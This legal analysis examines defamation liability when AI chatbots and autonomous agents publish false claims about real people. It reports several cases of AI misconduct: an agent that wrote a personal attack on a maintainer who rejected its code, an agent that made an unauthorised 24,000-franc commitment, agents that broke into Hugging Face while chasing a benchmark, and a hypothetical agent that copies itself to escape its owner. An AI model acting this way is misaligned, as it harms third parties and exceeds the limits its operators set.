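Goldman points out that if OpenAI's warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits against chatbot companies over hallucinations have no future. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, describes this as having a benefit, because it gives the companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. Walters's lawyer compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who starts every story by admitting it may not be true. He also cited a Georgia precedent in which labelling a novel "fiction" did not by itself defeat the claim, because readers could still take a character's conduct as fact about a real woman.

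Even if Cason was right about Riehl, very little of her reasoning applies to an agent's blog. Riehl had the warnings, the document and a chat in which ChatGPT contradicted itself. Someone who searches for a builder's name and finds a page about his supposed conviction has none of these, and no reason to check court records. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the court gave weight to Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT without creating a general "reasonable AI user" test. For a public web page, the natural standard is how an ordinary visitor would read it, and that visitor would take a plain report of a conviction as fact.

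Shambaugh's case is in between. The agent openly presented itself as an AI, and many of its first readers were programmers who knew how unreliable such programs can be. But the passages Shambaugh quotes contain no warning about errors, and some commenters sided with the agent anyway.

An operator might therefore put "written by an AI agent" at the top of every page, which could help in a borderline case. Courts read words in context, and some American courts are already more likely to treat angry anonymous posts on internet forums as opinion than they are a news report. A reader who knows that a program wrote "It's insecurity, plain and simple" has good reason to take it as a guess, since the program cannot have known what Shambaugh felt.

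The label should make much less difference to a specific accusation. A page that gives the builder's full name, an offence, a court and a date still reads as a report of something that happened. "Written by an AI agent" identifies the author but does not warn that the contents may be false. A stronger label, such as "this page may contain errors about real people", would be closer to OpenAI's warning. But a court that accepted it as a complete defence would let any operator publish accusations about anyone by adding one line of text. I expect most courts to resist that, although none of the rulings described here decides the point.

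A screenshot, search result or AI summary may repeat the accusation without its warning label, so people who see only the copy get no warning. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false claims in its AI search summaries, and that Google is contesting the ruling. Tedone expects warnings to lose force even in chatbot cases as people come to trust the systems more. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether labels make readers more sceptical.

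### Proving harm

In American courts, special damages cover financial losses that the claimant can trace to the statement, such as a cancelled contract. Actual damages can also cover distress and a damaged reputation, but the claimant needs evidence of them. Presumed damages require no such evidence and can cover false accusations of crime and attacks on someone's honesty in their trade.

The builder may have to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages, even though a false report of a conviction seems like an easy case for them. The Constitution requires this proof, even from a private person, when the statement involves a matter of public concern, and courts often treat crime as one. The seriousness of the accusation could therefore make it harder for the builder to recover damages without proof of loss.

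Walters tried to avoid this rule by relying on a 1985 Supreme Court case, *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*. A credit agency had told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor was bankrupt, because a teenage employee had confused the firm with one of its former workers. A jury awarded the contractor $50,000 plus $300,000 in punitive damages. The Court treated the report as a private matter and allowed presumed damages without proof of actual malice. The mix-up closely resembles those that language models make, and the case shows that a falsehood with five readers can be worth suing over. But the subscribers had to keep the report confidential, whereas an agent's blog is open to everyone, so an operator could argue that the precedent does not apply.

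In English law, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks Walters would have struggled with this too, since his only reader recognised the error. An agent's post can meet the requirement more easily because it stays online and strangers may believe it, but the claimant still has to show that it changed, or is likely to change, somebody's opinion of them.

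The number of readers is a poor guide to how much damage a post does. A post with a dozen readers may do none, or one of them may be deciding whether to hire the person it describes. If that person has an unusual name and little else online, the post may be among the first search results for years. If an employer's AI tool summarised the attack on Shambaugh, as he feared, the summary might leave out the agent's "I think" and the argument about code that prompted the attack. An opinion that was protected on the original page could then reach the employer as an unqualified statement about his character.

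Such losses are very hard to prove, because an employer who rejects a candidate rarely explains why, and the candidate may not know the post exists. Businesses are better placed because they can count lost orders, while a person whose only evidence is unanswered job applications has no comparable figure to give a court. The Minnesota solar company that sued Google over its AI summary, for example, claimed $24.7 million in damage for 2024, according to 報新聞.

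The victim of an agent's post is better off than Walters in one respect, because a blog post can be corrected or deleted. Walters argued that asking OpenAI for a correction would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and nobody can retract a finished chat. With a blog post, a request makes sense if the victim can find someone to send it to. 報新聞 advises people to take screenshots before they ask for anything to be removed. Screenshots are particularly important with an agent, which may edit or delete the page within minutes and leave the victim without proof of what the page said.

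## Who counts as the publisher of an agent's post

A builder whom an agent has falsely described as a convicted criminal still has to show that a particular person published the statement. Under American law, publication can be negligent as well as intentional. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, covers communication "by a negligent act", so someone who carelessly leaves a libellous letter where visitors are likely to read it may have published it. The possible publishers of an agent's post are the operator, the model provider, the makers of the agent framework and, at least in theory, the agent itself.

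### The operator as publisher

The simplest way to count the operator as the publisher is to treat the agent as a tool. The American Law Institute took this view of software in its 2006 Restatement of agency law, which describes a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way the user did not expect. On this view, the woman with the website about builders published the false claim of a conviction much as if she had scheduled a post, because she opened the account and meant strangers to read whatever the agent wrote.

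Publication is about the act of communicating, so an agent's operator can be the publisher of a sentence she didn't know existed. Similarly, a newspaper company publishes every page of its paper, including those its directors never read. The operator could object that she wanted accurate profiles and, unlike someone who schedules a post, didn't choose the words. But her ignorance of the words matters more to the separate question of fault.

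Her reply would be stronger if she had never given the agent a public outlet. Suppose she had connected it to her email only to sort invoices, and it sent an accusation to all her contacts. She could then argue that she had not meant to communicate anything to anyone, and the claimant would have to show that connecting the agent was careless.

An operator who learns of a false post and leaves it online is in a weaker position. The Restatement also covers people who know that defamatory material is on display on property they control and unreasonably fail to remove it. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a bartender put off removing graffiti about a woman from the bar's toilet wall after her husband complained. A California appeal court held that a jury could find the bar's owner responsible for publishing it. A blog is not physical property like a wall, but its operator can usually delete a post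 in seconds. MJ Rathbun's operator admits hearing about the bad reactions while the post was still up. If they knew by then what the post contained, they would struggle to deny responsibility for keeping it online.

Canadian law makes it easier to hold the operator liable. *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026), a law firm's commentary prompted partly by the attack on Shambaugh, explains that Canadian claimants need not prove carelessness or intent. Anyone who "aided, assisted, and advised" in a publication can also be liable for it. The lawyers think an operator might meet this description by giving an agent its role and objectives, or by failing to add safeguards against defamatory output. They consider individuals more exposed to liability if the rules they set make disparaging posts more likely. The line in MJ Rathbun's soul document about not letting humans "bully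 or intimidate" it would be useful evidence of such a rule, provided the operator wrote it. The argument that a missing safeguard counts as assistance is weaker, and the lawyers present it as a possible ruling, not settled law.

### Why an agent is not an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An agent's operator resembles an employer, since it assigns the work and benefits from it, but the rule applies only when another person has committed a wrong. An employee who libels someone has broken the law, and the victim can sue both the employee and the employer. An agent has no legal duties, so it can't commit a wrong for its operator to answer for unless a court pretends that it is a person for this one purpose.

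Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, nevertheless borrows two related rules from the law on human workers. The control test separates employees from independent contractors. A client who asks for a result and leaves the method to a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, but an employer who controls how the work is done is liable for the employee's. Under the "frolic and detour" rule, an employer remains liable when an employee makes a small detour from their work, but not when the employee goes on a frolic, abandoning the job for their own purposes.

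Yao illustrates the control test with a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The agent was pursuing the goal he had set, but by a means he had not authorised. Yao therefore compares it to a contractor and places liability mainly on whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such commitments unchecked. Yao uses the term "frolic" for cases where an agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. The user is then no longer liable, and the developer faces strict product liability, which applies to a defective product however careful its maker was.

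To tell these situations apart, Yao would have courts examine the agent's log and ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting a third party, without confirmation?

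In the Shambaugh case, the operator had given the agent a blog and the goal of finding bugs, submitting fixes and blogging about the work. The post affected a third party, and the operator says they did not review it. It is harder to tell whether the attack served the operator's goal or a new one. It could have been a crude attempt to get the code accepted, since the agent linked to it under the closed request. But the agent also described a "takedown" in its log, which could mean it had adopted a new goal. Yao divides the incident into stages and treats the writing of the attack as the point where the agent drifted from its task. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer might still bear the main responsibility.

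Comparing agents to contractors has two drawbacks. The victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor, but if the law releases an agent's operator, the victim can pursue only distant software companies. The comparison also rewards operators for not paying attention, because the less they direct an agent's methods, the more it resembles a contractor. An instruction like "You respond, dont ask me" would count in the operator's favour. Yao partly avoids this by counting it against operators when they knowingly grant an agent autonomy. But a court that does so is judging the operator's own care, which it can do without comparing the agent to any kind of worker.

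### Careless supervision

A claim for careless supervision rests entirely on what the operator did. The term "negligent supervision" usually refers to supervising people, so a court might prefer to call this careless use of a tool. Either way, it doesn't matter that an agent, like a car, is not a legal person. Shambaugh could point out that the operator gave a program a public blog with no review, let it rewrite the file that shaped its character, and left it running for days.

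The operator's best defence is that they couldn't have foreseen the attack. Nobody appears to have told the agent to insult people, and in February 2026 few hobbyists would have expected a coding agent to answer a rejected contribution with a personal attack. Yao discusses a reply from the legal scholar Lior, who argues that courts can ask whether this general type of failure was foreseeable, even if the particular failure was not. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but does not accept that it settles how to divide the blame among several parties.

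The woman with the website has a weaker defence, because it is well documented that language models make errors about little-known people. Future operators of coding agents will also find it harder to claim they were surprised, since the Shambaugh case was widely reported.

Courts also consider how easily the defendant could have prevented the harm. Yao proposes that an agent describe any high-risk action and wait for a human to approve it. The coding tools Claude Code and Codex already have approval settings for actions such as running commands or using the network. These settings are designed for technical risks, and Yao wants similar checks before an agent publishes factual claims. Someone who publishes one profile a night could read it first in a minute or two. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to approving everything, and an operator who approves a post without reading it does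 nothing to protect the builder.

### The model provider and the framework maker

The model provider's system composed the false sentence, so a claimant might compare the provider to a ghostwriter, who can be liable for a libel along with the newspaper that prints it. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes a hypothetical case in which a football player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI platform together.

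Google already faces such a claim as a model provider in the Delaware suit brought by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that its chatbot Bard spread false accusations that he had committed serious crimes. Claims Journal reports that Meghan Adams, the judge who let the suit proceed, recognised "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this early stage. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. He says he learned this from the chatbot itself, which is weak evidence because the chatbot is accused of inventing facts. Adams would not rule out the allegation before the parties had exchanged evidence, but her ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone.

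Starbuck has an advantage over the victim of an agent's post, because Google both made the model and ran the service on which people read its answers. With an agent, the provider sends text to the operator's software, which may post, save or discard it. The provider chooses neither the subject nor the audience. American law can make an original author liable for repetition that they had reason to expect. A company that sells a model for use in agents has reason to expect that customers will publish some of the model's text, but much less reason to expect any particular libel. Shambaugh would also have to find out which company to sue, since the agent switched between models from several providers.

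A product liability claim doesn't require the provider to be a publisher. The victim would argue that the software was defective because it could post accusations about people without any check. Yao favours this approach when an agent has drifted from its task, but product liability law developed mainly to deal with physical injury and property damage. American courts are also generally reluctant to let claimants avoid the limits of defamation law by bringing the same complaint as a different type of claim.

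In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a companion chatbot that Yao uses as an example, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in May 2025, but only as far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. That distinction is a difficulty for the builder, because a missing approval step looks like a defect in the app, but the harm comes from the content of the post. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it mainly covers injury, property damage and lost data, not damage to reputation.

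The framework maker has more influence than the model provider over how an agent behaves between instructions. OpenClaw's makers designed the heartbeat that wakes the agent and the file it may rewrite. Yao criticises this kind of design because asking for permission once, at set-up, does little after an agent has been acting for days. A claimant could argue that releasing such software without an approval step for public posts was negligent.

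The makers could answer that they gave away a general-purpose program and that the operator decided to let it post without review. A court might well accept this, as it would for the maker of a free blogging program. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

HIIG raises the possibility of using the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of some general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. HIIG also notes that several parties might share responsibility for a customised OpenClaw agent. But regulators enforce the Act's duties, so a breach would not in itself entitle the victim to damages.

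### Causation across models and sessions

A claimant must also connect the harm to something the defendant did or failed to do. This is easy when a person types a request and posts the answer, but much harder with an agent that works for days. The false post about the builder could have come about like this:

1. On Monday, the agent searches for the builder's name and finds a court report about another man.
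2. A model from one company summarises the results and merges the two men into one.
3. The agent saves the summary in its memory, without the link to the court report.
4. On Thursday, a new session loads the summary, and a cheaper model from a second company writes the profile from it.
5. The agent posts the profile through the blogging service.

The second model reported its source accurately, and the first wrote a private note that nobody had asked it to publish. The framework dropped the link that would have revealed the mistake. The woman gave one instruction, weeks earlier. Whoever is held responsible for one of these steps can argue that the harm depended on someone else's.

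This doesn't necessarily defeat the claim, because several people can be legal causes of the same harm. Yao notes that courts have long been able to divide fault among defendants or hold each of them liable for the whole loss. The builder doesn't need to explain how the error arose to show that the woman's website published it. How it arose matters more if he sues one of the companies, or if the woman wants them to share the cost.

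The best evidence would be a complete record of prompts, tool calls and approvals, but the people he would sue often hold that record. Yao suggests that if a developer or deployer controlled the logging and the records are missing or selective, courts should be able to presume that the missing records were unfavorable to that party, or shift the burden of proof. That seems fair for a company with a large engineering team. A hobbyist might not know what the software records, though it would be reasonable to expect MJ Rathbun's operator to have kept a copy of the soul document before letting the agent edit it.

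### Can a defendant blame the AI?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision to reject this excuse. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, called the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity a "remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal did not think he had to check one part of the site against another.

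Reingold and colleagues think a court could extend this reasoning to defamation. That is plausible for a company whose agent posts on the company's own site. But *Moffatt* was about negligent misrepresentation, which requires someone to rely on false information and be harmed as a result. The passenger was a customer, and the airline owed him a duty of care. The builder has no such relationship with the woman who profiles him. *Moffatt* is still a useful example, but the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

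California has put a similar principle into law. According to Yao's summary, AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence in itself, that the system caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers operators as well as companies, so MJ Rathbun's operator could not end a Californian lawsuit simply by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

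AB 316 removes a defence, but defendants could still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else caused the harm. The claimant must still prove every element of defamation, including publication and fault.

None of the defamation rulings described so far concerns an operator whose agent posted by itself. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) describes a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case as a test of AI-generated content. How much the case could settle about agents depends on whether a person chose to publish the text.

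One 2026 lawsuit targets the operator of autonomous agents, but over hacking rather than defamation. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to beat a benchmark. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. OpenAI had made the model and was also running the agents, so the state did not have to choose between provider and operator. In October, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make the companies behind agents liable for such break-ins, though it would not help people defamed by an agent.

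The law on unauthorised acts by agents is unsettled even for hacking. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan wrote in August 2026 that nobody was quite sure who is liable for an agent that breaks into a company without instructions. Defamation is harder still because the wrongful act consists of words, and no human may have read them before they appeared.

### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

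Nobody can sue an agent today, and an agent has no money of its own. Delaware is considering a partial exception. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) set out a plan for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* explains that an autonomous system could run an AIC, and the company could sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.

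The trial would take place in a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily eases some rules and supervises the results. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that a state committee studying business uses of AI proposed the legislation in June. The draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would need the support of three-fifths of all members in each house. Lawmakers are likely to introduce it in 2027.

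A Fortune (2026) commentary by the plan's proponents argues that banning autonomous businesses would not work and that a legal identity would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". This would help a victim who otherwise had only an account name. But winning against a company is worth little if it has no money. The builder would need the AIC to hold assets or insurance, or he would need the right to pursue the people who set it up. If the AIC shielded those people, he could be worse off than if he sued the woman directly.

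The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, questions how courts would apply existing doctrine to a company with no human making its decisions, and whether the activity log the statute provides for could become the evidence that defeats the liability shield. It suggests that Delaware might make AICs permanent before courts answer these questions, because the state earns more than $2 billion a year from company registration.

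Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay, who wrote the plan, also have a stake in it. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would run the programme, and Nay heads Norm Ai, the company building it. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October to request documents. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) identifies transparency as a big open question. For defamation, the more basic limit is that someone would have to register the company, and an anonymous hobbyist running a "social experiment" has little reason to do so.

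### Agents with no owner

Lopez, founder of an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, describes a hypothetical agent, "Lucy", that would fall outside all of these arrangements. Lucy has web access, an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet. It opens a new wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running without its creator. Lopez says nobody has documented such a system but existing technology would allow it. If Lucy published a libel, the victim would have no current operator to sue.

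Even so, someone must have started Lucy. A court could ask whether that person was careless to give a program money, server access and the means to copy itself, as it might with someone who let a dangerous animal escape. The claim would be harder to prove if Lucy had changed a lot since then, but losing control of Lucy wouldn't excuse the carelessness that led to it. The company renting out the server could also switch Lucy off once it knew about the problem.

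An agent whose owner stays hidden is a more immediate concern than an agent with no owner. MJ Rathbun claimed to have deployed itself, but an operator later came forward. The person an agent attacks can't tell at first whether it has an anonymous owner or none, but if there is an owner, tracing can still find a defendant.

### The Shambaugh case under each account

Shambaugh's three explanations of how the attack came about lead to different legal positions. The table assumes that he could identify the operator and point to a false, damaging statement in the post, which would be difficult. In the third column, "operator" means the person behind the account.

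| Route | Agent acted alone (75%) | Operator ordered or approved it (20%) | No agent, a human did it (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator as direct publisher | Good argument, because they set the agent up to blog | Very strong | Very strong |
| Operator as employer | Weak, because an agent is not an employee | Unnecessary | Does not apply |
| Careless supervision | Plausible, but they may not have foreseen an attack | Unnecessary | Does not apply |
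| Model provider | Weak, and the model is unknown | Weaker, because a human wanted the attack | Weak, and only if a chatbot wrote it |
| Framework maker | Weak | Very weak | None |
| Agent itself | None | None | None |

The operator is the best defendant whoever wrote the post, so Shambaugh could decide whom to sue without settling that question. Authorship would matter later, when he had to prove fault. An operator who ordered the attack knew roughly what it would contain, while one who was asleep may have known nothing about it. Shambaugh could use the operator's messages and the agent's session logs to establish which happened, but the operator is the person most likely to have them.

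## Whose fault has to be proved

MJ Rathbun's operator says they did not review the attack on Scott Shambaugh before it went online. How much this would help the operator in an American court depends on whether Shambaugh is a public figure. A private person has to show only that the operator was careless, but a public figure has to show that the operator knew the post was false or had serious doubts about it, which is hard to prove about someone who had not read it.

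### Actual malice and negligence

The standard for public officials comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that contained several errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who oversaw the police, sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that officials must prove actual malice to win damages for a false statement about their official conduct. Three years later it extended the rule to other public figures. Despite the name, actual malice does not mean spite. The claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil claims.

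The *Times* had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement, but the staff who accepted the advertisement had not checked them. The Court considered this careless at most. Actual malice must be "brought home" to the people in an organisation who were responsible for the publication, so it isn't enough that a colleague had the correct information.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set the minimum fault that a private person must prove. A magazine had falsely portrayed Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, as a communist with a criminal record, and its managing editor had made no effort to check. The Court held that states could choose their own standard for private claimants as long as they required some fault, and most states chose negligence. The Court reasoned that public figures can usually get the press to carry their reply, and that most have sought attention and accepted its risks.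 The builder whom an agent has falsely described as a convicted criminal has no such access to the press and has not sought attention.

Some powerful people want to abolish the actual malice rule, and Justice Clarence Thomas is among its critics. The Supreme Court left it in place again in mid-2026, when it refused to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz in his suit against CNN. Masnick and Dark Helmet welcomed the refusal in *Actual malice*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt.

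### Is a volunteer maintainer a public figure?

Celebrities are public figures for every purpose. Other people become public figures for a limited purpose when they step into a particular public controversy to influence its outcome. Mark Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure because of his radio shows about gun rights.

Shambaugh helps maintain widely used software, but most of its users have probably never heard of him. The operator's lawyer could argue that programmers were already debating code written by agents, and that Shambaugh took a side when he closed the request on a public page. That is a lot to infer from one routine decision. Gertz had written books, held posts in civic organisations and taken on a client in a case that was in the news, and the Court still treated him as a private person.

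*Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) is an even closer match. A US senator publicly mocked the federal funding of a scientist who studied aggression in monkeys. The scientist had published papers and answered reporters' questions after the attack. The Court still held that he was a private person, because defendants cannot make someone a public figure through the attention their own attack caused. Shambaugh's blog posts and press coverage after the attack therefore shouldn't make him a public figure in a suit over the original post.

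If another agent attacked Shambaugh over his public call for traceable operators, a court might well treat him as a limited-purpose public figure. The same goes for a maintainer who had campaigned against machine-written code before an agent attacked them. The people most likely to provoke an agent by speaking out about agents may therefore have to prove a higher degree of fault.

### England and Canada

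English and Canadian claimants need not prove fault, so once the builder had shown that the website defamed him, the woman who runs it would have to establish a defence. Truth is a defence, but the accusation was false. The Defamation Act 2013 also protects an English defendant who reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada created a similar defence for people who tried diligently to verify what they published.

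An operator who never read her agent's post can hardly have believed that publishing it served the public, and she cannot have tried to verify it. Her ignorance of the post would therefore count against her in England or Canada, although it may protect her in the United States.

A lawsuit by Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, could have let a Canadian court apply these rules to AI. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that a First Nation near Halifax confronted MacIsaac with a Google AI summary that falsely said he had serious criminal convictions. The First Nation cancelled his concert and later apologised publicly. In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. He alleged fault even though Canadian law did not require him to, blaming the summary's "defective design" and claiming that Google should have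 known the program could produce false information. On 29 July he filed a notice ending the lawsuit without giving a reason. No court had ruled on his claims.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

The most detailed American ruling on fault since *Walters* came in Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, five days before MacIsaac gave up. The suit concerns 22 outputs from Google's AI tools, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They falsely accuse Starbuck of serious crimes and misconduct, and four place him at the January 2021 US Capitol riot. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Starbuck is seeking more than $15 million, according to The Daily Record (2025).

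Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure for the purpose of Google's motion to dismiss the case, so he had to allege actual malice. His main argument is that he had told Google about the problem again and again before the outputs appeared. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, describes these warnings, taking his account as true because a judge must do so at this stage:

- On 13 December 2023, Starbuck complained on X about false statements by the chatbot Bard and tagged Google, its chief executive and a chief scientist. A Google employee contacted him the same day.
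- On 22 February 2024, he complained on X again and tagged a senior director of Google's AI work, who then followed his account. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had been unable to help him and had submitted her resignation.
- On 31 July and 12 August 2025, he sent letters that Google's legal department received. The first of the 22 outputs came two days after the second letter.

The letters are the most important of these warnings, but neither side had filed copies, so Adams had not seen them. She reasoned that they might have listed the same falsehoods and reached the people who police the outputs, and that those people might have done nothing. Google objected that its lawyers were not responsible for what its models produce. Adams replied that courts had said very little about how the "brought home" rule works for AI, and that she could not rule out that the legal department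 shared this responsibility. She also allowed Starbuck to rely on the posts on X about Bard, an older product, because Google later merged it into Gemini.

Google also relied on *Walters*, where the judge found no actual malice. Adams pointed out that the Georgia court ruled after the parties had exchanged evidence, and that Walters had not shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Starbuck says he had warned Google in advance.

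Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's alleged admissions that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google argued that Starbuck could not accuse its AI of constantly inventing things and then ask the court to believe these answers. Adams let both allegations stand because it was at least possible that the AI could inspect its own design and keep track of its users. She inferred from the figure that some of those users had seen the 22 outputs. She also relied on two people who had approached Starbuck in person, one of whom believed he had taken part in the riot.

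This is generous to Starbuck. A language model doesn't normally have access to a count of its past readers or to its makers' private intentions, and an exact figure such as 2,843,917 is the sort of detail that models make up. Google's records could settle both matters once the parties exchange evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls the confession a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice, and Adams used the same word.

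The motion failed mainly because Delaware requires so little of a claimant at the start of a case. A Delaware court dismisses a claim only if the claimant could not win on any reasonable reading of the alleged facts, while a federal court requires the claim to be plausible. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), a recorded discussion of the case between two law professors, describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive.

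Adams did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed that it can for the purpose of the motion. She did not decide whether Google's warnings about errors protect it, because she had no evidence of what those warnings said or who had seen them. She also did not decide who at Google was responsible for the outputs, or whether Delaware or Tennessee law applies. Starbuck still has to prove his case, including actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

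Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025, after its chatbot also falsely placed him at the Capitol riot. He and Meta settled in August, agreeing to work together on reducing political bias and false content, so no court ruled on whether Meta was at fault.

### Wolf River Electric, a business with lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company suing Google over an AI summary, probably does not have to prove actual malice. Its sales staff noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. The state had never sued Wolf River, but according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said Google searches had led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

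The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of one lost contract. On 5 March 2025, a customer contacted Wolf River about what Google had shown them. The chief executive assured the customer that it was false, but the customer still cancelled a $150,000 contract. Eugene Volokh, who wrote the post, considers the case much stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses.

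The sums in press reports differ because they come from different documents. In a letter served on Google with the complaint in March 2025, Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In June it estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. No court has tested either figure. To prove even the lower one, Wolf River would have to show that customers cancelled because of Google, and it would take about 165 lost contracts of $150,000 to reach that sum.

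The only notable ruling so far was about which court should hear the case. Google wanted to move it from state to federal court, but it had to apply within 30 days of learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. On 9 January 2026, federal judge Jeffrey Bryan held that Google had learned this from the March letter and that its June application was far too late, so he sent the case back to state court in Minnesota. His order did not address fault, and the following month Quinn Emanuel still wrote that the early results of AI defamation suits favoured developers.

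### Fault after a warning

The clearest way to prove human fault for an AI's error is to show that someone learned of it and did nothing. When Starbuck sued Google, Volokh argued on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that continuing to publish false statements after executives and lawyers knew about them might amount to actual malice. He added that the company must have this knowledge, not just the AI. His paper *Large Libel Models?* develops the idea, proposing that an AI company should have to block a specific falsehood once notified of it.

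James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is making the same argument in a federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Google's AI summaries falsely described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence. Keene says he complained twice that month and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error. He alleges that the false claim reappeared in June 2026. In September the judge, who treats him as a limited-purpose public figure, let part of his case continue. If Keene can prove that the same falsehood returned a year after Google apologised, he will have stronger evidence of fault than a chatbot's admission.

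The strongest objection is that a company cannot simply delete a false sentence from a language model. The model generates each answer anew, so the next falsehood may have different wording or content. Some of the later statements in Keene's complaint, for example, concern how serious his past offences were, not a life sentence. Google could block every answer about Keene, but users would then also lose accurate information about him. Google made a version of this argument against Starbuck when it said he should have explained how it could fix the problem. Adams found no authority that required Starbuck to explain this at the start of a case, but a jury would want to know how Google could fix it.

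A complaint also doesn't prove that the person who received it knew the truth. People often deny true reports about themselves, and American courts do not expect publishers to believe every denial. A warning is stronger evidence if it includes something the recipient can easily check. The builder could attach a certificate showing that he has no criminal record and the court report about the other man of the same name.

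Fault is harder to prove against an agent's operator because an agent usually publishes a post once, before anyone has had a chance to complain. When a chatbot repeats an error after a warning, each answer is a new publication by a company that has already heard about the error. Courts generally judge actual malice by what the defendant knew at the time of publication, and in *Sullivan* the Supreme Court did not accept the newspaper's failure to retract as adequate proof. The builder's complaint would therefore help most if the agent repeated the accusation, or if the court treated leaving the post online as a further publication, like the graffiti on the bar's wall.

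The operator, on the other hand, has an easier remedy, because she can delete the post without retraining anything and tell the agent to stop writing about the builder. An operator who ignored a documented complaint would have little defence to a claim of negligence. But to complain, the builder first has to find out how to reach her.

### Fault in the design

A claimant can also look for fault in earlier decisions about a system's design. MacIsaac's reference to "defective design" was such an argument. It suits people who learn of a falsehood only after losing a job or a contract because of it, when a warning would be too late to prevent the loss.

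It is hard to show what a careful company would have done differently. A claimant has to name a specific precaution and show that it was affordable and would probably have prevented the harm. After *Walters*, complaining that a company released an error-prone chatbot is not enough. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh suggests that a program could, for example, check the quotations it attributes to real people before displaying them.

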